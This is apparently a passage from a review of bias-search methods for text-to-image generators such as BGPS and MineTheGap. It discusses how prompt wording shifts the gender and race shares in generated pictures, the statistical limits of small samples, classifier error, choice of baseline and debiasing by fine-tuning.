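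Prompts mined on one generator also work on others. Each of the four generators scored as most biased on its own mined prompts, but still scored as biased on prompts mined for the other three. An auditor could therefore search on an open model, where pictures are cheap, and then try the prompts on a commercial one. The newer generators also showed less variety. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the least biased by this measure, followed by versions 2.1 and 3, and Flux was the most biased.

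A run of 25 rounds requires 15 × 15 × 25 = 5,625 pictures. The number of rounds comes from the comparison with repeated asking, so other runs may have been longer or shorter. If a commercial service charged four cents per picture, such a run would cost $225, and 100 requested prompts with ten pictures each would cost $40. Running BGPS's beam search on finished pictures could require up to 20,000 pictures for a single prompt, which would cost up to $800.

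No published study appears to compare MineTheGap with PEZ or BGPS. Their existing results can't be compared directly because MineTheGap scores lack of variety rather than a target share, so a prompt that produces only women can get the same score as one that produces only men. A direct comparison would be simple to set up, though, because MineTheGap's genetic search works with any score. Cohen and colleagues showed this by having it search for prompts that produce mostly red, green or blue pictures, which it found within four rounds. Replacing their score with the target share from an image classifier would give it the same goal as BGPS.

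### Captions compared with optimised prompts

In 2024, Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison for prompt inversion, and asking a model did well there too. They compared PEZ and three other optimisers with BLIP-2, an ordinary captioning model that describes a picture in a sentence. They also tested PRISM, in which a language model that accepts pictures writes a prompt, receives the resulting image and tries again.

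They took 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, generated ten pictures from each, and used each method to recover a prompt from the pictures. They then generated new pictures from the recovered prompts and compared them with the originals using FID and KID, two standard measures of how much two sets of pictures differ, where lower is better. The last column shows how close the recovered prompt is in meaning to the original.

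| Method | FID | KID | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 209.8 | −0.001 | |
| PRISM | 262.0 | 0.0385 | 0.440 |
| BLIP-2 | 270.1 | 0.0489 | 0.397 |
| PEZ | 280.4 | 0.0482 | 0.346 |

PEZ reproduced pictures better than the other optimisers. It roughly tied with the captioner, BLIP-2, on KID but did worse than it on the other two measures. For a picture of a goblin, BLIP-2 wrote about a "green troll in a tree", while PEZ produced a string that included "loki", "goofy", "creepy" and "orc". BLIP-2 was also faster, since it writes its caption in one go while PEZ ran for 3,000 steps.

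The optimisers lost because they maximised CLIP similarity to the target picture, which is only loosely connected with what the generator draws. The search itself worked, since all of them achieved a higher similarity than the captions did, and higher even than the original prompts. This should be less of a problem for BGPS and the bias-search version of PEZ, because they use the generator's own activations.

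The results also suggest that knowledge of language can improve a search's results as well as the wording of its prompts. Of the four optimisers, AutoDAN is the most similar to BGPS because it builds its prompt from left to right with a beam search. When Williams and colleagues let a language model influence AutoDAN's choice of tokens, the pictures generated from its prompts came much closer to the originals. Without the language model, AutoDAN did about as well as random search.

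The parallel is limited because a captioner is given the picture it describes, while a language model asked for prompts that favour women gets no information from the generator and has to rely on stereotypes it learned in training. PRISM addresses this by giving the language model its earlier prompts, the pictures they produced and a judge's ratings. MineTheGap uses its scores to select prompts, but its instructions for writing mutations include only the selected prompt, not its score or pictures. Giving the language model the target share of each earlier prompt would be a small change, and would provide evidence of which of its assumptions hold for the generator.

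## What the discovered prompts show about a model

The description that follows a job title can affect the pictures more than the job itself. When Plitsis and colleagues fixed the job and used BGPS to write only the description, the descriptions could make nurses mostly male and engineers mostly female. The table compares the results for all six jobs they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with those for Mistral's neutral descriptions.

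| Occupation | Men, neutral | Men, BGPS | Women, neutral | Women, BGPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Doctor | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Engineer | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Librarian | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Nurse | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Scientist | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

The female share rose by 35 to 47 percentage points and the male share by only 11 to 22. Women started from a lower share in most of these jobs, so they had more room to gain, but that can't fully explain the difference, because nurses started out mostly female and the female share still rose more. Leaked cues such as "her" may account for part of it. The paper gives neither the guidance weight nor a margin of error for these shares.

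### Descriptions that go with men or women

Some of the reported shifts come from a single phrase. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt about a scientist raised the male share from 65% to 95%. For artists, "focusing intently" raised it from 58% to 79%, while "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women.

Plitsis and colleagues conclude that the model associates thought and seriousness with men, and emotion and warmth with women. One of their prompts for male engineers describes the engineer "getting lost in thought in front of a computer screen". One for female engineers describes the engineer wearing a red dress and serving cake with a joyful expression. The dress almost specifies the gender, so the cake and the joyful expression may have contributed little to the model's generating women.

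They describe these examples as hand-picked and don't report how many prompts went against the pattern. At least one of the printed prompts did, since a radiologist "intently studying an X-ray image" came out female in 60% of the pictures.

A prompt can also skew two attributes at once. A prompt describing a jazz musician holding a saxophone is among the examples from the search for men, all of which produced only pictures of men. Nearly the same prompt, with a thoughtful expression added, is among the examples that produced mostly black people. A search that records only gender or only race would miss the skew in the other attribute.

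### Objects, activities and places

Plitsis and colleagues also ran BGPS on four kinds of prompt that need not mention a job. The table gives their results. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures, assuming that the missing pictures showed no usable face.

| Prompt | Search | Men | Women | Missing | Men among classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Neutral | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
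| Object | For men | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Object | For women | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Activity | Neutral | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Activity | For men | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Activity | For women | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Context | Neutral | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Context | For men | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Context | For women | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
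| Place | Neutral | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Place | For men | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Place | For women | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

The paper reports that BGPS raised the target share in all four scenarios. The raw figures support this, but part of the increase comes from more pictures having a visible face. In the search for women doing activities, the female share rose from 0.35 to 0.52 and the male share from 0.35 to 0.48, so the split between women and men hardly changed among the pictures the classifier could label.

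The clearest results are for men in activities and contexts, where about nine in ten classified pictures showed a man. The neutral object prompts can't serve as a baseline because 90% of their pictures are missing. The prompts found for women had odder wording, with average perplexities of 104 to 175, compared with 36 to 70 for men, though the intervals around these averages are wide.

### Which words do the work

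To find out how BGPS increases bias, Plitsis and colleagues compared the words in its occupation prompts with those in Mistral's neutral ones. They call words that appear only in the BGPS prompts "injected" and words that appear only in the neutral prompts "deleted". Words in both sets are "augmented" if BGPS uses them more often and "dampened" if it uses them less. In the search for men, BGPS dampened most of the shared words and replaced about half of all the words, mostly with ones associated with male images. Plitsis and colleagues conclude that BGPS increases bias mainly by adding new words rather than by repeating male-associated words that Mistral already used.

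That conclusion needs a control that compares two batches of neutral prompts, to show how much of the replacement is ordinary variation. By the paper's diversity figures, 100 neutral prompts of about 13 words each contain roughly 500 different words, many of which must appear only once. A second batch of 100 would also lack many of those words and contain many others.

A second measure ranks words by how strongly they go with one gender:

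$$\delta_w = p_w - p_{\bar w}$$

Here $p_w$ is the average male share of the prompts that contain the word $w$, and $p_{\bar w}$ is the average for the prompts that don't. The words most associated with men include "engineer", "mechanic", "focusing" and "thoughtful". Those most associated with women include "librarian", "gardener", "creating" and "intricate".

The measure doesn't separate a word's effect from the effects of the words around it. Suppose four prompts mention a wrench and average 85% men, while the other 96 average 75%. "Wrench" then scores 0.10. If all four prompts are about mechanics, and prompts about mechanics that don't mention a wrench also average 85% men, the word adds nothing. Deleting the word and generating new pictures would show whether it has an effect of its own.

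### Other evidence that wording shifts the pictures

Li and colleagues made controlled changes of this kind on the same model, with 200 pictures per occupation. Their imbalance score is zero when the split is even. Adding a scarf to a prompt about an assistant raised the score from below 0.6 to over 0.9, while adding a briefcase made pictures of secretaries more balanced. The colour of a hat also affected the score. Green hats increased the imbalance for assistants and several other office jobs but reduced it for farmers and guards.

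These effects largely cancel out across occupations, and the unmodified model averaged 0.69 both with and without added clothing or objects. Scores for individual occupations did change, such as those for nurses, which fell from 0.97 to 0.63, and assistants, which rose from 0.26 to 0.35. A list of plain job prompts can therefore estimate a model's average bias reasonably well, but not its bias on a particular sentence.

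Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, generated 500 pictures for each combination of occupation and template. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, but "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women. Gangadharan, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *An Adversarial-Attack Approach to Assess Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, added words with positive or negative connotations to prompts and report that slight changes could significantly alter who appeared. They generated 324 pictures, one for each of 54 prompts on each of six models, which is too few to measure the effect of any particular word.

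Rewording a prompt can change the gender balance of the images even when the meaning stays the same. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had people label about 2,000 Stable Diffusion portraits. Women made up 23% of the portraits for "A photo with the face of one person" and 55% for "a photo with the face of a person".

This 32-point difference is slightly larger than the 30 points that "with intense focus" added for scientists, and a stereotype about the word "one" is not a plausible explanation for it. A large shift is evidence that the model responds to the wording, but it doesn't show that the model links concentration with men. To test for that link, an auditor would have to try several phrases about concentration in several sentences and compare the shifts with those from harmless rewordings.

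### How much ten pictures can establish

Each BGPS average is based on about 1,000 pictures, but a single prompt has at most ten. If all ten show men, the 95% confidence interval for the true male share is 0.69 to 1. If seven of the ten show women, the interval for the true female share is 0.35 to 0.93.

Two of the published prompts describe a "medical professional in a modern hospital setting" who wears a lab coat. The pictures were 67% male when the prompt included a stethoscope and 70% female when it included a clipboard. If those figures mean six men out of nine and three out of ten, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time, so it is weak evidence about how the model distinguishes doctors from administrators.

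Selecting only the most extreme prompts makes the error worse. Suppose 100 prompts all have a true male share of 0.65. Each has about a 1.3% chance ($0.65^{10}$) of producing ten men in ten images, so one or two of the 100 should do so by luck. An auditor who reported only those prompts would make a moderate skew look like a total one.

The average target share isn't affected by this, because Plitsis and colleagues generate new pictures for every prompt after the search has finished. Luck may have helped a prompt survive the search, but it doesn't carry over to pictures made from new noise. The problem arises when someone uses these new pictures to choose examples. They can avoid it by choosing the prompts first, then generating another set of pictures and reporting only the result from that set.

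The researchers may have generated more than ten pictures each for "with intense focus" and "ethereally beautiful", since shares of 95% and 84% can't come from ten, but the paper doesn't give the number. If the two scientist prompts had 20 pictures each, the difference between 65% and 95% would be barely statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04). That calculation doesn't correct for how many other phrases the researchers looked at.

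Researchers differ widely in how many pictures they use. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) uses ten per prompt, like BGPS, but over 1,024 prompts. *BiasConnect* (2025) uses 48, and Teo and colleagues found 400 per batch a good compromise between computation and accuracy. If every picture shows a man, the lower limit on the true share of men is 0.93 with 48 pictures and 0.98 with 200. Retesting the 20 most interesting prompts with 200 pictures each would take 4,000 pictures, which is little computation compared with the search.

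Dai and colleagues measured how far results depend on the random starting noise. They scored how strongly each picture leaned towards a stereotype, and the scores for two pictures of the same scene correlated at only 0.62. Averaging the scores of three pictures gave a reliability of 0.83, and they recommend using at least three. Three pictures may be enough to compare generators over many scenes, but not to make a claim about one sentence.

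A prompt that produces only men isn't necessarily a discovery either, since prompts chosen without a guided search can do the same. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) ran 100 such prompts on three generators, and 31.7% of the 300 sets of pictures contained only men. Job prompts were the most skewed. BGPS can still add something by finding an unfamiliar prompt that produces skewed pictures, or a skew in a model that looked balanced.

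### Whether the search fools its own classifier

A search that maximises a classifier's score may find prompts that exploit the classifier's mistakes. If the internal classifier associates dim lighting or hard hats with one group, BGPS can raise the score by including them in prompts, regardless of who appears in the pictures.

Something similar happens with reward models, which are trained to score how good a picture is or how well it fits the prompt. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt fixed and adjusted the starting noise to raise the score. With two of the reward models, ImageReward and HPS, over 80% of the pictures that had shown black people were afterwards classified as showing white people. The prompts didn't mention race, so the change came from biases the reward models had learned in training.

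BGPS's score is at least meant to depend on gender or race, and the separate evaluation classifiers offer some protection against a search that exploits quirks in the model's internal activations. On the original model, those classifiers classified 92% of the images as men at the higher guidance weight, compared with 69% for Mistral's neutral prompts. The finished pictures would not have changed so much if the search had mainly exploited such quirks.

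Checking with a separate classifier doesn't catch mistakes that both classifiers make. The one that checks gender was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The internal classifiers are usually trained on CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality selection from the same collection. If Shi and colleagues trained theirs that way, both may have learned to treat long hair or make-up as a sign of a woman, and a search that favours long-haired men would then appear to have found women.

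The race classifier used for checking was trained on FairFace, a different dataset, so it should be more independent. Replacing it with the model from *BiasIG* (2026) would add little, since that model was also trained on FairFace.

### Errors in the measured share

Even an accurate classifier can distort a share. Let $p$ be the true female share, and let $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_m$ be the fractions of women and men that the classifier labels correctly. The measured female share is then

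$$\hat p = \alpha_f\,p + (1-\alpha_m)(1-p)$$

Teo and colleagues solve this for $p$ to correct the measurement:

$$p = \frac{\hat p - (1-\alpha_m)}{\alpha_f + \alpha_m - 1}$$

One test of the correction used StyleGAN2, a face generator whose true female share was 64% by hand labelling. A classifier with 97% accuracy measured 61%, and one with 86% accuracy measured 53%. After correction, both estimates came within a percentage point of the true share.

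If a classifier is equally accurate for both genders, its errors pull the measured male share towards 0.5. At 95% accuracy, a measured share of 0.92 would correspond to a true share of about 0.97. These errors may therefore make BGPS's strongest results look weaker than they are.

The correction assumes that the error rates measured on photographs also hold for the new pictures. This is especially doubtful in a bias search, because the search may select prompts that produce hard cases. Hand-labelling a few hundred pictures from the discovered prompts would provide error rates for those prompts.

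Discarding unclear pictures can also distort the share. Seshadri and colleagues keep only pictures with a single face for which the classifier is at least 90% confident, and *BiasIG* discards pictures that its model repeatedly fails to label. Both rules remove obvious mistakes, but they also remove people whose appearance is ambiguous, and a prompt about protective masks could lose most of its pictures.

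### Objections to labelling people who don't exist

Some objections would apply even to a classifier that always agreed with human labels. *Bias at the End of the Score* warns that sorting synthetic people by appearance risks reinforcing the idea that race and gender are visible facts about a face. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore describe their labels as "perceived presentation", and specify that this means presentation as perceived by the models in their pipeline.

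One method avoids training a classifier to predict race or gender. It compares each generated picture with photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects stated their own race and gender, and finds the group it most resembles in a model's embedding space. These self-reported labels are better founded, but the result still depends on which images the model places close together. The researchers who used this method also tried measuring skin tone, but found that the measure was highly sensitive to lighting and shading and ignored features such as hair texture.

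The best argument for using apparent gender anyway is that pictures convey stereotypes through what viewers see. If nearly everyone sees a man in every picture of a scientist, the pictures reinforce the stereotype even if the label itself is philosophically questionable. By that argument, the standard should be how people see the pictures, and a classifier is acceptable only as far as it agrees with them. The user study by Cohen and colleagues was more direct because it asked people to compare the pictures.

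Using only two gender labels also hides any bias against non-binary people. Adding a third label would not solve this, because guessing from appearance who is non-binary risks misrepresenting the group, as Seshadri and colleagues point out.

The four race labels hide differences within each group. The checking classifier counts Middle Eastern and Latino people as white, so if a phrase about crime or religion changed the pictures from northern Europeans to Middle Eastern people, the measured share of white people would stay the same. Plitsis and colleagues note that an auditor could use classifiers with finer categories, given enough labelled data to train them.

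### What to compare a share with

Whether an unequal share counts as biased depends on the baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose almost nine in ten nurses are women. BGPS's female share of 0.87 for nurses would then match the workforce, while the 0.52 from neutral prompts would under-represent women. If the baseline is an even split, the neutral prompts gave a nearly balanced result and BGPS exposed a strong bias.

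Most of these studies count a model as unbiased when its images show each group equally often. Seshadri and colleagues define bias as a departure from 50%, and *Aligned but Stereotypical?* measures distance from a uniform distribution. This standard needs no outside data and works for any prompt. It makes more sense for gender than for race, because few if any countries divide evenly into the four racial groups the classifiers distinguish.

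Labour statistics are a suitable baseline for a generator that is supposed to depict the world as it is, but they differ between countries and cover only jobs. There are usually no figures for the prompts that BGPS is designed to find, such as those describing scientists with intense focus.

A third baseline is the data that the model learned from. Seshadri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's pictures for 62 occupations with pictures from its training collection, LAION, whose captions mentioned the same jobs. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

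$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. The average across all the occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.6 points.

Much of this came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. Captions tend to state a person's gender when it is unusual for the job. 68% of captions for female mechanics did, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The test prompts never state gender. Among pictures of engineers whose captions had no gender words, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

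Seshadri and colleagues reduced the average amplification to 8.7 points by leaving out captions with gender words, and to 4.4 by also choosing captions that resembled the prompts. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.7.

Plitsis and colleagues cite this work as evidence that diffusion models amplify social bias, but its main finding is that most of the apparent amplification disappears in a fair comparison. The same method could help explain BGPS's results. LAION is public, so a researcher could collect captions about scientists who are concentrating and count the men in the pictures. A high count would suggest that the model had learned to associate these scientists with men from its data. The association could still be harmful, since a model can faithfully reproduce a stereotype.

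Image search results are another possible baseline. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) compared 16,000 generated images, labelled by people, with 8,000 Google Image Search results for the same prompts. This comparison works for prompts that no statistics cover, and it shows what a user would have found by searching instead, but the search engine has its own biases.

The natural baseline for a claim about a single phrase is the same prompt without that phrase. An auditor can then say, for example, that the phrase raised the share of images showing men by 30 percentage points, without deciding what that share should be.

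### Whether the prompts help to fix the model

A discovered prompt is more useful if training on it reduces bias on prompts the model has not yet seen. Plitsis and colleagues tested this in one preliminary experiment. They made two copies of the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, which already had 10,000 training steps, and trained each copy's text encoder for another 2,000, one on BGPS prompts and the other on the standard occupation prompts. The table shows the male share for each copy when BGPS afterwards searched for prompts that produce images of men, at three guidance weights. At a weight of zero, the language model writes prompts without guidance.

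| Guidance weight | More training on standard prompts | More training on BGPS prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.41 ± 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.47 ± 0.05 |

The difference at a weight of 100 is 24 points, far more than the margin of error. Raising the weight from 0 to 100 increased the male share by 14 points in the copy trained on standard prompts but by only 2 points in the other copy, so the extra training seems to have made the model's male share harder to increase.

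However, half of the 24-point difference is already there at a weight of zero, where the test prompts are ordinary sentences from the language model. BGPS prompts have the same form as those sentences, unlike the standard occupation prompts. So some of the benefit may come from training on varied, natural descriptions, whether or not a search selected them for bias. Training a third copy on Mistral's neutral prompts would separate the two effects and show whether BGPS's compute-heavy search is necessary.

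The experiment also tested only the search for men. All three male shares after training on BGPS prompts are below one half, so the training may have shifted the whole model towards women, which would make a search for women succeed more easily than before. Opposite biases on different prompts could also cancel out in the average. Running the search for women on both copies, and measuring the imbalance for each prompt, would show whether the model had become more balanced or had only shifted towards women.
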